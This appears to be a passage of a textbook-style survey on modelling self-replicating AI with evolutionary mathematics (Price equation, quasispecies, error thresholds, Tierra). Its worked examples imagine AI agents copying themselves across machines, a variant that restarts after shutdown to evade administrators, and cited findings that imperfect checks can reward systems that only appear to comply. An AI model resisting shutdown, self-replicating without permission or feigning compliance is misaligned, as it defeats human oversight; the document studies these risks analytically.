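# Digital evolution, memetics and self-replicating AI: have the equations been written?

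## What would a full model of evolving AI have to contain?

Digital evolution is the change, over many generations, in a population of computer programs that copy themselves imperfectly. Researchers have studied it since the early 1990s in systems such as Tierra, a simulated computer in which short self-copying programs mutate and compete for space. Memetics applies a similar idea to culture, treating ideas, phrases and practices as things that people copy from one another. The idea that artificial intelligence might evolve is about as old as Tierra. In 1991, Farmer and Belin argued that self-reproducing artificial life-forms could evolve beyond human control (recounted in Lo and Zhao, 2026, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*).

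Suppose AI agents (language models connected to tools that let them run commands) copied themselves from machine to machine, and the copies differed a little from the originals. Some variants might be harder to shut down or quicker to make further copies. To calculate whether these traits would spread, how fast, and where they would stop, we would need equations and numbers to put into them.

### Three variants of one program

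For example, three variants of a program, A, B and C, might each have 100 copies running on a large network with room to spare. A and B copy themselves equally often, but B restarts after some shutdowns, so administrators remove it less often. C copies itself faster than either, and the extra traffic draws attention to it. The rates below are invented.

| Variant | Copies made, per running copy per day | Copies lost, per running copy per day | Net growth rate per day | Running copies after 30 days |
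|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 448 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2,009 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 182 |

In a month B goes from a third of the population to 76 percent of it. C, the fastest copier, falls to 7 percent.

Each variant is a replicator, meaning a thing that exists in copies and whose features affect how many copies there are. Its fitness is the expected number of copies it leaves per generation or, when copying is continuous, as it is here, its net growth rate. Fitness in this sense does not measure usefulness to people. B is the fittest of the three because it is hard to switch off, but an administrator might well think it the worst.

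Heredity means that copies tend to resemble their originals. In the table, every copy of B is another B. If each new copy were equally likely to be A, B or C, whichever variant made it, B's share would still rise a little because its running copies last longer, but it would level off at about 44 percent. Variation means that different types exist, and imperfect copying may supply new ones. A population that began with only A and copied it perfectly would grow but still contain only A.

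### Lewontin's conditions

The best-known short statement of what evolution requires is in *The Units of Selection* (1970), where the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour; different types survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations. He later weakened the third principle to require only that the varying trait be heritable, since a trait can evolve even when fitness is not inherited. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith discusses both versions in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) and gives a simple example. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, average height rises in the next generation even if height has no effect on fitness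 from then on.

The conditions do not include life or intention. If a type with some heritable feature leaves more copies than its rivals, the feature becomes more common, whatever the type consists of. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allowed for cultural inheritance. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in an excess of broth will change in proportion if they divide at different speeds. His plainest non-living example is the test-tube experiments of Spiegelman and his colleagues, who supplied RNA molecules with a copying enzyme and building blocks. In the presence of a chemical that inhibits copying, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0, so selection favoured the mutant even though the molecules had no aims. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute.

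Lo and Zhao apply the same point to AI, where systems whose behaviour supports more replication can become prevalent without any intention to reproduce. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, uses the capacity for Darwinian evolution to test whether a language model is alive, rather than assuming that it is. His test is stricter than Lewontin's conditions because it requires a system to copy itself. Engineers often improve bus schedules with genetic algorithms, which copy, vary and select candidate schedules, but a schedule cannot copy itself, so by Hintze's test it is not alive. Under Lewontin's conditions, it doesn't matter who does the copying, so a model that engineers install on thousands of servers can be a replicator without ever having copied itself. Researchers dispute, however, whether AI development amounts to natural selection, as shown by the exchange with the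 philosopher Maarten Boudry in *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026).

A population can have variation, heredity and fitness differences and still not change. Godfrey-Smith takes an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which individuals differ in wealth, richer ones leave more offspring, and offspring resemble their parents fairly closely (the slope of the line that best predicts offspring's wealth from their parents' is 0.74). But offspring also tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents, and this decline exactly offsets the gain from selection, so the distribution of wealth stays the same from one generation to the next. Predicting what a population will do therefore requires quantities as well as these three conditions.

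### Six parts of a full model

A full model of an evolving population of AI agents would have to specify six things: the unit of inheritance, the copying rate, the loss rate, the variation kernel, how inherited traits map to behaviour, and the feedback between the population and its environment.

A full model first has to specify which inherited unit it counts. In an AI system, this could be the weights, the numbers that training has set inside the neural network. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) name prompts, memories, adapters (small add-ons that modify a model), tools, code and policies as other candidates. The choice of unit can determine whether a lineage counts as able to evolve. Hintze points out that an agent which copies its own weight file makes an exact copy, so a lineage of such copies replicates but cannot evolve. If the unit is instead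 a note in the agent's memory, which the agent rewrites as it works, the same act of copying can pass on considerable variation.

A model also benefits from separating the inherited unit from the thing that acts in the world. The philosopher David Hull introduced the word "interactor" for an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, causing some replicators to leave more copies than others. *Units and Levels of Selection*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the distinction. The running agent would be the interactor, and the weights or the prompt would be the replicator. Copying need not be very faithful. Godfrey-Smith notes that, if the other conditions are met, offspring only need to be more like their parents than like randomly chosen individuals.

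The copying rate has to be a rate per unit of time. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of individual that reproduce by splitting in two, one after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves two offspring, but the fast type doubles each day while the slow type grows by a factor of about 1.41, the square root of two. For AI the differences could be far larger. Copying a weight file takes almost no computation, whereas Hintze found that a small pre-trained language model needs billions of tokens (fragments of text) and days of processor time to pass on its abilities by teaching a successor. Failed copies also complicate the count. In one of Hintze's experiments, a tiny language model output a "genome", the text of a program that trains a new model to output the same text. He sampled 20 offspring in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. The rest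 had errors that stopped them from reproducing, so an observer who counted 20 offspring per parent would have overestimated fitness by more than a third.

Administrators delete copies, machines fail, and companies replace old versions with new ones. The loss rate covers all of these events, and a tendency to persist affects it directly, as with variant B. Losses alone can change a population's make-up, but Godfrey-Smith regards such culling as a fragment of evolution by natural selection, because nothing reproduces.

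An average loss rate can mislead when many copies fail together. Copies of one AI model share weights and often infrastructure, so a single fault may affect all of them. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a model with two possible actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. Suppose a successful individual leaves three offspring, an unsuccessful one leaves none, and action *a* succeeds in 70 percent of generations. A lineage whose members always choose *a* has the highest average, 2.1 offspring per individual, but it dies out the first time *a* fails. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if 70 percent of its members choose *a* and 30 percent choose the alternative. A full model therefore has to include how losses are correlated as well as their average rate.

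The variation kernel is the table of probabilities that a parent of one type produces a copy of each other type. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, writes it as a matrix Q, where Q<sub>nm</sub> is the probability that a parent of type *m* has offspring of type *n*, and the entries for each parent add up to one. For the three program variants, the table has nine entries. Suppose that B's restart feature is fragile, so that only a fraction *q* of B's copies have it and the others come out as A. The number of B programs then grows at a rate of 0.20*q* − 0.10 per day, which exceeds A's rate of 0.05 only if *q* is above 0.75. If more than a quarter of B's copies lose the feature, B's share of the population shrinks, even though each B still leaves more copies in total than each A.

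The kernel's entries need not come from random error. Godfrey-Smith allows variation to be directional, even directed towards improvement. Lo and Zhao compare three cases: populations whose inherited behaviour is fixed, populations that pass on what they have learned, and agents that generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. Each case would have a quite different kernel.

Heredity passes on text or numbers, but survival depends on what a running agent does, so a full model also needs a map from the inherited information to behavior. The tendency of interest here is a drive, an inherited disposition to pursue an outcome, such as staying in operation or making copies, whether or not the agent consciously represents it. Lo and Zhao use about the simplest map possible, in which an individual inherits a probability of taking one action rather than another. A drive to reproduce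 could then be a high inherited probability of spending resources on replication.

Real programs are less orderly, and small errors in them can have very different effects. In Hintze's experiment, an error changed the file name "offspring.model" to "ox.tering.model", so the new model went into a file the system never looked for, and that line of descent ended. He then added 1,027 bytes of comments, text that a computer copies but does not execute. An error there changed "ever" to "evs." and had no effect on behaviour, though all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it, as did all 20 offspring of one of those. Without the map, we cannot say whether changing a sentence in an agent's prompt would make it resist being switched off.

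The last part is feedback, which means the rates no longer stay constant. Suppose administrators notice variant B as it spreads, and its loss rate rises by 0.01 for every ten percentage points of the population it occupies. When B reaches half the population, its loss rate is 0.15, the same as A's, and it no longer has an advantage. With the fixed rates in the original table, B would have taken over the network. People may also respond by helping. In Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution, humans restore AI systems after failures and may favour those that have benefited them, while what the AI systems do affects how the human population grows. As the AI population grows, there is less human help for each system, and strict penalties combined with imperfect checking can reward systems that only appear to comply. Harris's model leaves most of this out. Humans control fitness by allocating computing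 resources, but, as he acknowledges, the AIs do not communicate with one another or adjust how they design successors in response to what people do.

A coarser list is enough for some purposes. Rana and Singh want regulators to check an AI deployment for five properties: autonomous replication, heritable persistence, mechanisms of variation, selection pressures, and access to an environment such as cloud computing or the web. They aim to decide when controls are due, and knowing that an evolutionary loop exists may be enough for that. Forecasting what the loop will produce also requires knowing the rates of the processes involved.

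### Three senses of "formulated"

Formulating the equations of AI evolution can mean writing down an identity, a model with assumed parameters, or a calibrated model.

The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into a selection part and a transmission part. Harris derives it in a few lines by rearranging terms. It is an identity, true by definition, so it holds for AI programs as it does for finches, and no observation could refute it. It therefore also yields no forecast by itself, because filling in next month's terms would require already knowing next month's copying and inheritance.

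The table of variants A, B and C is a model whose outcome follows by arithmetic from assumed rates that no one measured. Serious theory often has this form, and it can help show what matters. Harris proves that in his model fitness need not rise over time and may fall towards zero. He also proves that fitness converges on the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. Finding out which result applies to actual AI systems requires observation.

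A calibrated model uses parameters estimated from observation, so its predictions can fail. In Lewontin's example from the evening primrose, *Oenothera*, pollen carrying one version of a gene, R, has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 in fertilisation over pollen carrying the alternative, r. He divides the frequency of r by 2.7 in each generation and finds that it should fall tenfold in 2.3 generations, so such genes ought to be very rare unless selection at some other level opposes the loss. That prediction could be checked against real plants. The example also shows that an incomplete model can give the wrong answer even when its parameters are well measured. The calculation leaves out the half of a plant's genes that come through the ovule, where pollen does not compete. With that half included, a rare r would take about six generations to fall tenfold.

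Calibration must also avoid what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the classical problem of fitness. If B's fitness is defined as the number of copies B left, then "the fittest variant spread" is true by definition and predicts nothing. Fitness therefore has to be estimated from other data, such as an earlier period or a separate experiment. For example, two types of Spiegelman's RNA had doubling times of 2.0 and 4.1 minutes. These times imply that equal starting amounts will reach a ratio of about 35 to 1 after twenty minutes of unhindered growth, a prediction that a new test-tube experiment could prove wrong.

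The following chapters assess each theory, experiment and AI model by which of the six parts it supplies and whether each part is defined, assumed or measured.

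## Which equations describe any population of imperfect copiers?

The Price equation is the most general of these equations. George Price published it in 1970 for gene frequencies, then extended it to any two collections whose members can be linked as ancestors and descendants. It covers a single step of change. Equations based on more assumptions can describe how a population changes over many generations, how much copying error it can tolerate, or how likely a new lineage is to die out.

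### The Price equation, step by step

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it from a few definitions. A parent population contains several types. Type *i* has share q<sub>i</sub> and fitness w<sub>i</sub>, so average fitness is w̄ = Σ q<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>, where Σ means "add up over all types". After one round of copying, the fraction of the new population that descends from type *i* is

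q<sub>i</sub>′ = q<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub> / w̄

This fraction records descent, so if a program of type B produces a copy of type A, the copy still belongs to B's fraction.

Next, choose a trait and let z<sub>i</sub> be its value in type *i*. Let z<sub>i</sub>′ be the average value among the descendants of type *i*, whatever type they turned out to be. The population average then changes by

Δz̄ = Σ q<sub>i</sub>′z<sub>i</sub>′ − Σ q<sub>i</sub>z<sub>i</sub>

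Subtracting Σ q<sub>i</sub>′z<sub>i</sub> and adding it back changes nothing, but it lets us regroup the terms:

Δz̄ = Σ (q<sub>i</sub>′ − q<sub>i</sub>) z<sub>i</sub> + Σ q<sub>i</sub>′ (z<sub>i</sub>′ − z<sub>i</sub>)

The first sum is the selection part. It holds the trait values fixed and counts only the shifts in share. The second is the transmission part, which counts the differences between descendants and their ancestors. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* presents this line as a product rule for finite changes, much like the product rule in calculus. Price himself used statistical notation, which follows on substituting the formula for q<sub>i</sub>′:

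w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when types with more of the trait leave more copies. E is an average over the parents.

For example, suppose 90 percent of a population of programs are type A, with fitness 1.0, and 10 percent are type B, with fitness 1.2. Let the trait z be 0 for A and 1 for B, so that its average is B's share of the population. Average fitness is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.02. With perfect copying, the transmission part is zero, and B's share rises from 0.1 to 0.12 / 1.02 ≈ 0.1176.

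Now suppose that 5 percent of B's copies revert to A. The selection part is still +0.0176. B's descendants now have an average trait value of 0.95 instead of 1, so the transmission part is 0.1176 × (−0.05) = −0.0059. B's share rises only to 0.1118.

The derivation doesn't require the members of the population to reproduce. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) gives an example with three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A shopper takes the best one, so average quality goes from 0.5 in the shop to 0.9 in the basket. If she handles all the apples roughly and each loses 0.05, the total change is 0.40 from selection minus 0.05 from bruising, or 0.35. Since the equation applies to these apples, the fact that it also applies to a population of AI programs is no evidence that the programs are evolving in any interesting sense.

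The standard version requires every descendant to have an ancestor. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith removed this requirement, and Frank gives a simplified form of their result. If a fraction *p* of the new population has no ancestor in the old one, the usual change is multiplied by 1 − *p*, and we add *p* times the difference between the newcomers' average and the old average. In the example with reversion, suppose programmers write a tenth of the next generation from scratch and make them all type A. B's share then goes from 0.1000 to 0.1006, so the newcomers cancel nearly all of B's gain.

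### Does average fitness always rise?

Fitness is also a number attached to each type, so it can take the place of the trait z. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance. With perfect copying and fixed fitnesses the transmission part vanishes, which leaves

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness rises until only the fittest of the original types remains. Harris presents this as a discrete-time version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the example, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.0036, and average fitness rises from 1.0200 to 1.0235.

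The result does not hold when copies can mutate. Suppose that every program is a B and that 5 percent of copies revert to A. Average fitness begins at 1.2 and the variance is zero, so selection has no effect at first. One generation later, 5 percent of the programs are A and average fitness is 1.19. It keeps falling towards 1.14, where selection in favour of B exactly offsets the reversions. Average fitness can also fall under perfect copying if the fitnesses themselves change.

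Fisher's own theorem was arguably narrower. Frank traces to it the idea of separating the partial change caused by natural selection from everything else, which Fisher assigned to what he called the environment. On this reading, the theorem still holds when there is mutation, because it concerns only the part caused by selection, but it does not imply that average fitness will rise.

### Following every type over many generations

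To follow a population further, we need the fitness of every type and the whole variation kernel Q, where Q<sub>nm</sub> again runs from parent type *m* to copy type *n*. The replicator-mutator equation combines them. If x<sub>n</sub> is the share of type *n* and f<sub>m</sub> the fitness of type *m*, the next generation's shares are

x<sub>n</sub>(t+1) = Σ<sub>m</sub> Q<sub>nm</sub> f<sub>m</sub> x<sub>m</sub>(t) / f̄(t)

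where f̄ is average fitness. Each type *m* makes copies in proportion to its share and fitness, the kernel sorts the copies into types, and dividing by f̄ makes the shares add up to one. When copying is continuous, the equation becomes

dx<sub>n</sub>/dt = Σ<sub>m</sub> Q<sub>nm</sub> f<sub>m</sub> x<sub>m</sub> − f̄ x<sub>n</sub>

Here f is a copying rate. The equation assumes that all types disappear at the same rate, so losses don't affect the shares. If some types are harder to remove than others, we must subtract (d<sub>n</sub> − d̄)x<sub>n</sub> from the right-hand side, where d<sub>n</sub> is the loss rate of type *n* and d̄ is the average. A tendency to resist shutdown would lower a type's d<sub>n</sub>.

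*Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* places the Price equation in the same mathematical family as replicator dynamics, in which a type's fitness depends on how common the various types are, and the quasispecies model, which has constant fitnesses and mutation.

The chemist Manfred Eigen introduced the quasispecies model in 1971 to study self-copying molecules. Because the fitnesses are constant, we can multiply each column of Q by the fitness of the parent type and get a single matrix that takes the population from one generation to the next. For A and B, with 5 percent reversion, it is:

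| Copies of type | Left by each A | Left by each B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.00 | 1.14 |

If B starts at 10 percent of the population, applying this table repeatedly raises its share to 27 percent after ten generations and 69 percent after fifty, but never above 70 percent. At 30 percent A and 70 percent B, the table multiplies the number of each type by 1.14, so the proportions don't change. A mix that a matrix only scales up or down is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The table has a second eigenvector, a population of A alone, with eigenvalue 1.00. The mix with the larger eigenvalue is called the dominant eigenvector, and any population that contains some B approaches it.

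As Harris explains, the same holds for any finite number of types, provided that one eigenvalue is larger than all the others. A theorem by Perron and Frobenius guarantees that the largest eigenvalue is a real number and that its eigenvector has no negative entries, so the eigenvector can describe an actual population. The result is usually a cloud of related types that includes the fittest one. Eigen called this cloud a quasispecies. A cloud's long-run success depends on its eigenvalue rather than the fitness of its best member, so a cloud on a low, broad fitness peak may beat one on a high, narrow peak. The guarantee requires a finite number of types, so it does not cover Harris's own model, in which programs design their successors along an ever-branching tree.

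### How much error can selection tolerate?

Eigen's model also yields the error threshold, the copying error rate above which selection can no longer maintain the fittest sequence. To derive it, suppose that one sequence, the master, leaves σ copies for every copy that any other sequence leaves. It has L instructions, and the copier gets each one wrong with probability *u*, independently of the rest. An exact copy then has probability (1 − u)<sup>L</sup>. Suppose also that errors never turn another sequence back into the master, which would be rare in a long program. If the master's share is *x*, its share in the next generation is

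x′ = σ(1 − u)<sup>L</sup> x / (1 + (σ − 1)x)

When the master is rare, the bottom of the fraction is close to one, so the master can recover only if

σ(1 − u)<sup>L</sup> > 1

For small error rates, this means *u* must be less than about ln σ / L, where ln is the natural logarithm. The tolerable error rate is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the program but grows only with the logarithm of the advantage.

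A program of 80 instructions with an error rate of 0.01 per instruction has a 0.99<sup>80</sup>, or about 0.45, chance of copying itself exactly. If it copies itself twice as fast as its mutants, it leaves 2 × 0.45 ≈ 0.90 exact copies for each copy that a mutant leaves, so selection cannot maintain it. If it copies itself ten times as fast, it leaves about 4.5 and survives. Setting *x*′ equal to *x* gives its eventual share of the population, (4.48 − 1) / (10 − 1), or about 39 percent, with mutants making up the rest.

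| Advantage over mutants | Highest tolerable error rate at 80 instructions | Longest program tolerable at an error rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.86% | 68 instructions |
| Tenfold | 2.8% | 229 instructions |

In this model, a population that crosses the threshold loses the information in its master sequence but does not necessarily die out, because the mutants keep replicating. The threshold poses a well-known puzzle about the origin of life. Early molecules presumably copied themselves inaccurately and so had to be short, but it takes a long sequence to encode the machinery that corrects copying errors.

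The calculation treats every error as harmful and all mutants as equally fit. Real programs contain text that has no effect, like the comments that Hintze added to his self-replicating language model. If only 60 of the 80 instructions matter, the chance of a copy without a harmful error is 0.99<sup>60</sup>, or about 0.547, and a twofold advantage is enough because 2 × 0.547 ≈ 1.09, which is above 1. The threshold for a real program therefore depends on more than its length and error rate.

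### Will a new lineage survive?

The equations so far use shares and averages, which work well for large populations. But a new lineage begins with one copy, which can be deleted before it makes another. The birth-death process is the simplest model that includes this randomness. Each running copy makes another at rate *b* and disappears at rate *d*, independently of the others. The expected number of copies grows as e<sup>(b − d)t</sup>, so *b* − *d* is the growth rate. A copy lasts for a time 1/*d* on average and makes copies at rate *b* throughout, so it makes an average of *b*/*d* copies. This ratio is called the reproduction number, as it is in epidemiology.

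The probability of extinction follows from what happens first. Let *p* be the probability that the lineage of a single founder eventually dies out. With probability d/(b + d) the founder disappears before it has copied itself. With probability b/(b + d) it makes a copy first, and then there are two lineages, both of which have to die out. So

p = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] p²

This rearranges to (p − 1)(bp − d) = 0, which has the solutions 1 and *d*/*b*. When *b* is greater than *d*, the lineage dies out with probability *d*/*b*, the smaller solution. When *b* is less than or equal to *d*, extinction is certain.

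Suppose that *b* is 0.10 and *d* is 0.08 per day. The growth rate is then 0.02 per day, so a large population doubles in about 35 days. The reproduction number is 1.25, so each copy leaves more than one successor on average, but a lineage with one founder still has a 0.8 probability of eventually dying out. After 30 days the expected number of copies from one founder is 1.8, but about 64 percent of lineages have already died out, and the survivors average about five copies.

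A population that starts with more founders is much less likely to die out. If ten founders each fail independently with probability 0.8, all ten fail with probability 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 11 percent. The failures may not be independent, because a single security patch could remove all ten.

The three numbers also measure different things. If we raise *b* to 1.0 and *d* to 0.8 per day, the reproduction number and the extinction probability stay the same, but the growth rate is ten times higher, so a large population doubles in three and a half days instead of five weeks.

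### Does the Price equation explain anything?

The other equations make predictions once we supply their rates. Researchers disagree about what the Price equation does. Frank quotes Nowak and Highfield's complaint that it is "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology" and fools people into thinking they have built a model. Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to a footballer's advice that you win by scoring more goals than the other side.

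Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts that the equation makes no prediction but disagrees with the football joke, because a child learning the game does need to be told that the aim is to score more goals. He thinks the equation is meant to define selection for every case at once, which no model with particular assumptions can do. He says that anyone who speaks of selection has to specify the unit, the arena in which the units compete, the character under selection and the measure of success. Price similarly offered his mathematics mainly for deriving general relations rather than for numerical calculation.

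Frank replies that prediction always depends on what we put in. With the starting population and the rules of change, we can use the equation to calculate the next generation. We can also use it to work out the fitnesses and transmission changes that must have occurred, if we have both generations and a record of who descended from whom. To predict more than one generation ahead, we need rules that continue to apply. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* points out that with only two types, the average determines the whole distribution, so we can apply the equation repeatedly. With more types, the average is not enough to determine the distribution. An average trait value of 0.5 could come from a population split evenly between 0 and 1, or from one in which every program has the value 0.5 and selection has no variation to act on.

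Animal breeders use a special case of the identity to make forecasts. If the inherited component of a trait passes to offspring without systematic change, the Price equation reduces to R = h²S, where S measures how strongly the breeder selects, h² is the heritable fraction of the variation and R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. If the selected parents average 10 units above the herd and h² is 0.4, the offspring should average 4 units above it. Unlike the identity, this prediction can be wrong, because it depends on a measured h² and an assumption about transmission.

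Even without a forecast, the split can correct a mistaken explanation. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers in the previous generation. Songs became simpler and more predictable in all three scenarios, with curves that look almost identical. In the first, learners preferred singers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot some of the surprising parts. In the third, they preferred complex songs but forgot so much that songs became simpler anyway. A researcher who saw only the trend might credit selection in every case, even though selection favored complex songs in the third. It would be easy to make the same mistake about AI agents that became more persistent with each generation, because the change might come from how they rewrite themselves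 rather than from differences in survival.

However, reading the two parts as causes requires further assumptions. Okasha and Otsuka give two reasons in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*. First, covariance is not causation. If type B happened to run on more reliable machines, its measured fitness would be higher even though B itself did not cause the advantage. Second, the effects of selection and transmission need not add up. In the example where B rises by 0.0118, it would have risen by 0.0176 without reversion, so reversion made a difference of −0.0059. With equal fitnesses it would have fallen by 0.0050, so selection made a difference of +0.0168. The two differences sum to 0.0109 rather than 0.0118, because selection produces more copies of B and so more chances for a copy to revert.

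Van Veelen's more recent criticism, in *The Generalized Price Equation* (van Veelen, 2024), concentrates on the version of the Price equation that replaces the covariance with a regression slope multiplied by the variance of the trait. Suppose that one parent carries a gene and has two offspring, while another lacks it and has none. The slope is 2, which describes this pair exactly, but two parents are far too few to estimate the gene's effect.

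Van Veelen also shows that there are many equations like Price's, one for each statistical model of fitness, and that all of them are identities. For instance, suppose equal numbers of programs have none, half or all of some feature, and leave 1, 1 and 2 copies respectively. A straight line fitted to these points has a slope of +1, which suggests that the feature helps. A curve that fits them exactly has a coefficient of −1 on the feature and +2 on its square, which suggests that a little of it does harm. Both versions give the same, correct change in the feature's average. Van Veelen argues that the coefficients are meaningful only if the assumed model generated the data, and that ordinary statistics is needed to determine which model did.

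Gardner answers part of this by pointing out that the straight-line slope multiplied by the variance gives the right amount of selection however badly the line fits, so the equation does not assume that fitness is linear. But van Veelen does not dispute that the result is correct. *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, which concerns the conditions under which altruism evolves, argues that a good rule should also separate the fixed parameters of a model from the current state of the population. This stricter standard is the right one for forecasting, because a slope that changes whenever the mix of programs changes is a poor basis for predicting next month's selection, even if it summarizes last month's accurately.

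### What the equations leave blank

| Part of a full model | Where it appears | What remains blank |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of inheritance | The label *i* or *n* on each type | Which thing to count |
| Copying rate | Inside fitness, or separately as *b* | Its value for each type |
| Loss rate | Inside fitness, or separately as *d* | Its value, and how often copies fail together |
| Variation kernel | The transmission part, or the matrix Q | The entries |
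| Map from inherited traits to behaviour | Nowhere | All of it |
| Feedback with the environment | Only if the rates are allowed to vary | How they vary |

Researchers could measure the copying and loss rates, at least for types that already exist. The kernel is much harder to measure because it contains the probability of passing from each possible type to every other. Harris puts the number of programs that fit in one terabyte of memory at about 7 × 10<sup>2,408,239,965,311</sup>, too many for anyone to tabulate those probabilities. The error-threshold calculation avoids the problem by replacing the table with one error rate and one length. That may be reasonable when random errors change single instructions, but it is much less reasonable when a program rewrites whole parts of itself.

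The map to behaviour is missing because every equation here attaches fitness directly to a type. We can enter 1.2 for B and calculate the rest, but we cannot use the equations to work out why B has that fitness, or what fitness an untested variant of B would have. Replicator dynamics can include some feedback, since it lets fitness depend on the shares of the different types, but shares alone are often not enough. If administrators respond to the total number of copies, or to the damage the copies do, the model needs further equations for the administrators.

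## How do self-copying programs arise and evolve?

The equations above all take copying for granted. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could do it.

If a machine builds its offspring from a description, the offspring needs that description too in order to reproduce. If the description had to include itself, it would have to contain a description of a description, and so on without end. *From Idea to Reality* explains how von Neumann's design avoids this regress with three units. The building unit reads an information tape and builds whatever machine the tape describes, the copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the control unit coordinates the other two. If the tape describes all three units, the machine builds another machine like itself and gives it the duplicate tape. The tape doesn't have to describe itself because the machine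 copies its symbols directly, in addition to following them as instructions.

Von Neumann placed his machine in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to the states of their neighbours. In *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento describes a later implementation in which the parent also has to send the finished offspring a signal to start it running.

Things much simpler than von Neumann's machines can copy themselves. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he knew this and was looking for the least complexity at which machines could evolve. His machines have heredity because each carries a tape of instructions. If a symbol on the tape changes, the building unit makes a different machine, and the copying unit passes the change on to later generations. Damage to a machine's body doesn't change the tape, so later generations don't inherit it.

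### Tierra

Self-copying programs already existed in Core War, a game in which players' programs fight over a shared memory. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) judged them unlikely ever to evolve, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code stops a program working. Ray therefore simulated a computer, Tierra, whose machine code he designed to tolerate mutation. The simulation also contained his programs, because the real computer handled them only as data. Had they run directly on a real computer, they might have evolved into viruses that were hard to eradicate.

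Tierra has 32 instructions, which is similar to the number of amino acids (20) and codons (64) in the genetic code. Ray kept the number down by leaving out numerical arguments. Many machine languages include a number in some instructions, such as "jump to address 5,207", and each possible address makes a different instruction. He calculated that one language with nominally ten instructions really had about 10<sup>11</sup>, so a random change would rarely produce a useful one.

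Without numbers, programs refer to places in memory by a method Ray called address by template. Two of the 32 instructions, NOP-0 and NOP-1, do nothing when executed but can serve as markers. When a jump is followed by the pattern 0001, the system searches outwards in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, and continues execution from there. This lets a program find its own parts even after it has moved or gained a few instructions. Ray took the idea from molecules in a cell, which find one another by matching shapes rather than by coordinates.

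The programs, called digital organisms, copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a simulated computer, where they all share a memory of 60,000 instructions. Each organism owns the block of memory it occupies and may own a second, where it assembles its offspring. Other organisms cannot write to these blocks, but they can read them and execute the code in them.

Ray allocated processor time with a circular queue that he called the slicer. Each organism executes a few instructions and then waits for its next turn. If every organism gets the same number of instructions per turn, short programs have an advantage because they need fewer instructions to copy themselves. Ray could remove this advantage by making the number proportional to the organism's length.

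A second queue, the reaper, kills organisms once about 80 percent of the memory is full. New organisms join at the bottom, and the reaper kills from the top. An organism moves up a place when it executes an instruction that produces an error, and down a place when it succeeds at either of two difficult instructions. Either move happens only if its neighbour's error count allows the swap. Old and faulty organisms therefore tend to die first. Their code stays in memory until another organism overwrites it.

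Variation enters in three ways. The system flips a random bit in memory about once every 10,000 instructions executed. It also flips a bit once every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so an organism of 80 instructions copies itself without a copying error 92 to 97 percent of the time. Finally, instructions occasionally execute incorrectly, so a command to add one may add two or nothing.

### One copying cycle

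Ray wrote the first organism by hand while debugging the simulator. It is 80 instructions long and only copies itself. Forty-eight of its instructions are the do-nothing markers, arranged in groups of four.

The ancestor first measures its own length. It searches backwards for the pattern that marks its beginning, stores the address, and finds its end in a similar way. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length, 80 instructions, and requests a free block of that size. It then calls its copy procedure, a loop that copies one instruction into the new block, subtracts one from a counter, and repeats until the counter reaches zero. Finally, it executes the DIVIDE instruction. The parent can no longer write to the new block, and the offspring gets its own simulated processor and a place in both queues. The parent then goes back to request another block.

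This takes 839 instructions the first time and 813 each time after that, because the parent does not measure itself again. After about 400,000 instructions, the memory holds about 375 organisms and their unfinished offspring, and the reaper starts running.

The ancestor's code is its own description, whereas von Neumann's machine keeps its description on a separate tape. The processor executes the ancestor's code as a program, and the ancestor copies the same code as data. Ray compared this to the early world of RNA, where the same molecules would have carried the information and done the chemistry.

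### Parasites and resistant hosts

In the ancestor, the marker 1100 is at the start of the copy procedure and the marker 1110 is at the end of the program. A single bit flip in instruction 42 turns the first marker into the second, so an organism with this mutation measures itself only as far as the copy procedure. It calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only that many into its offspring.

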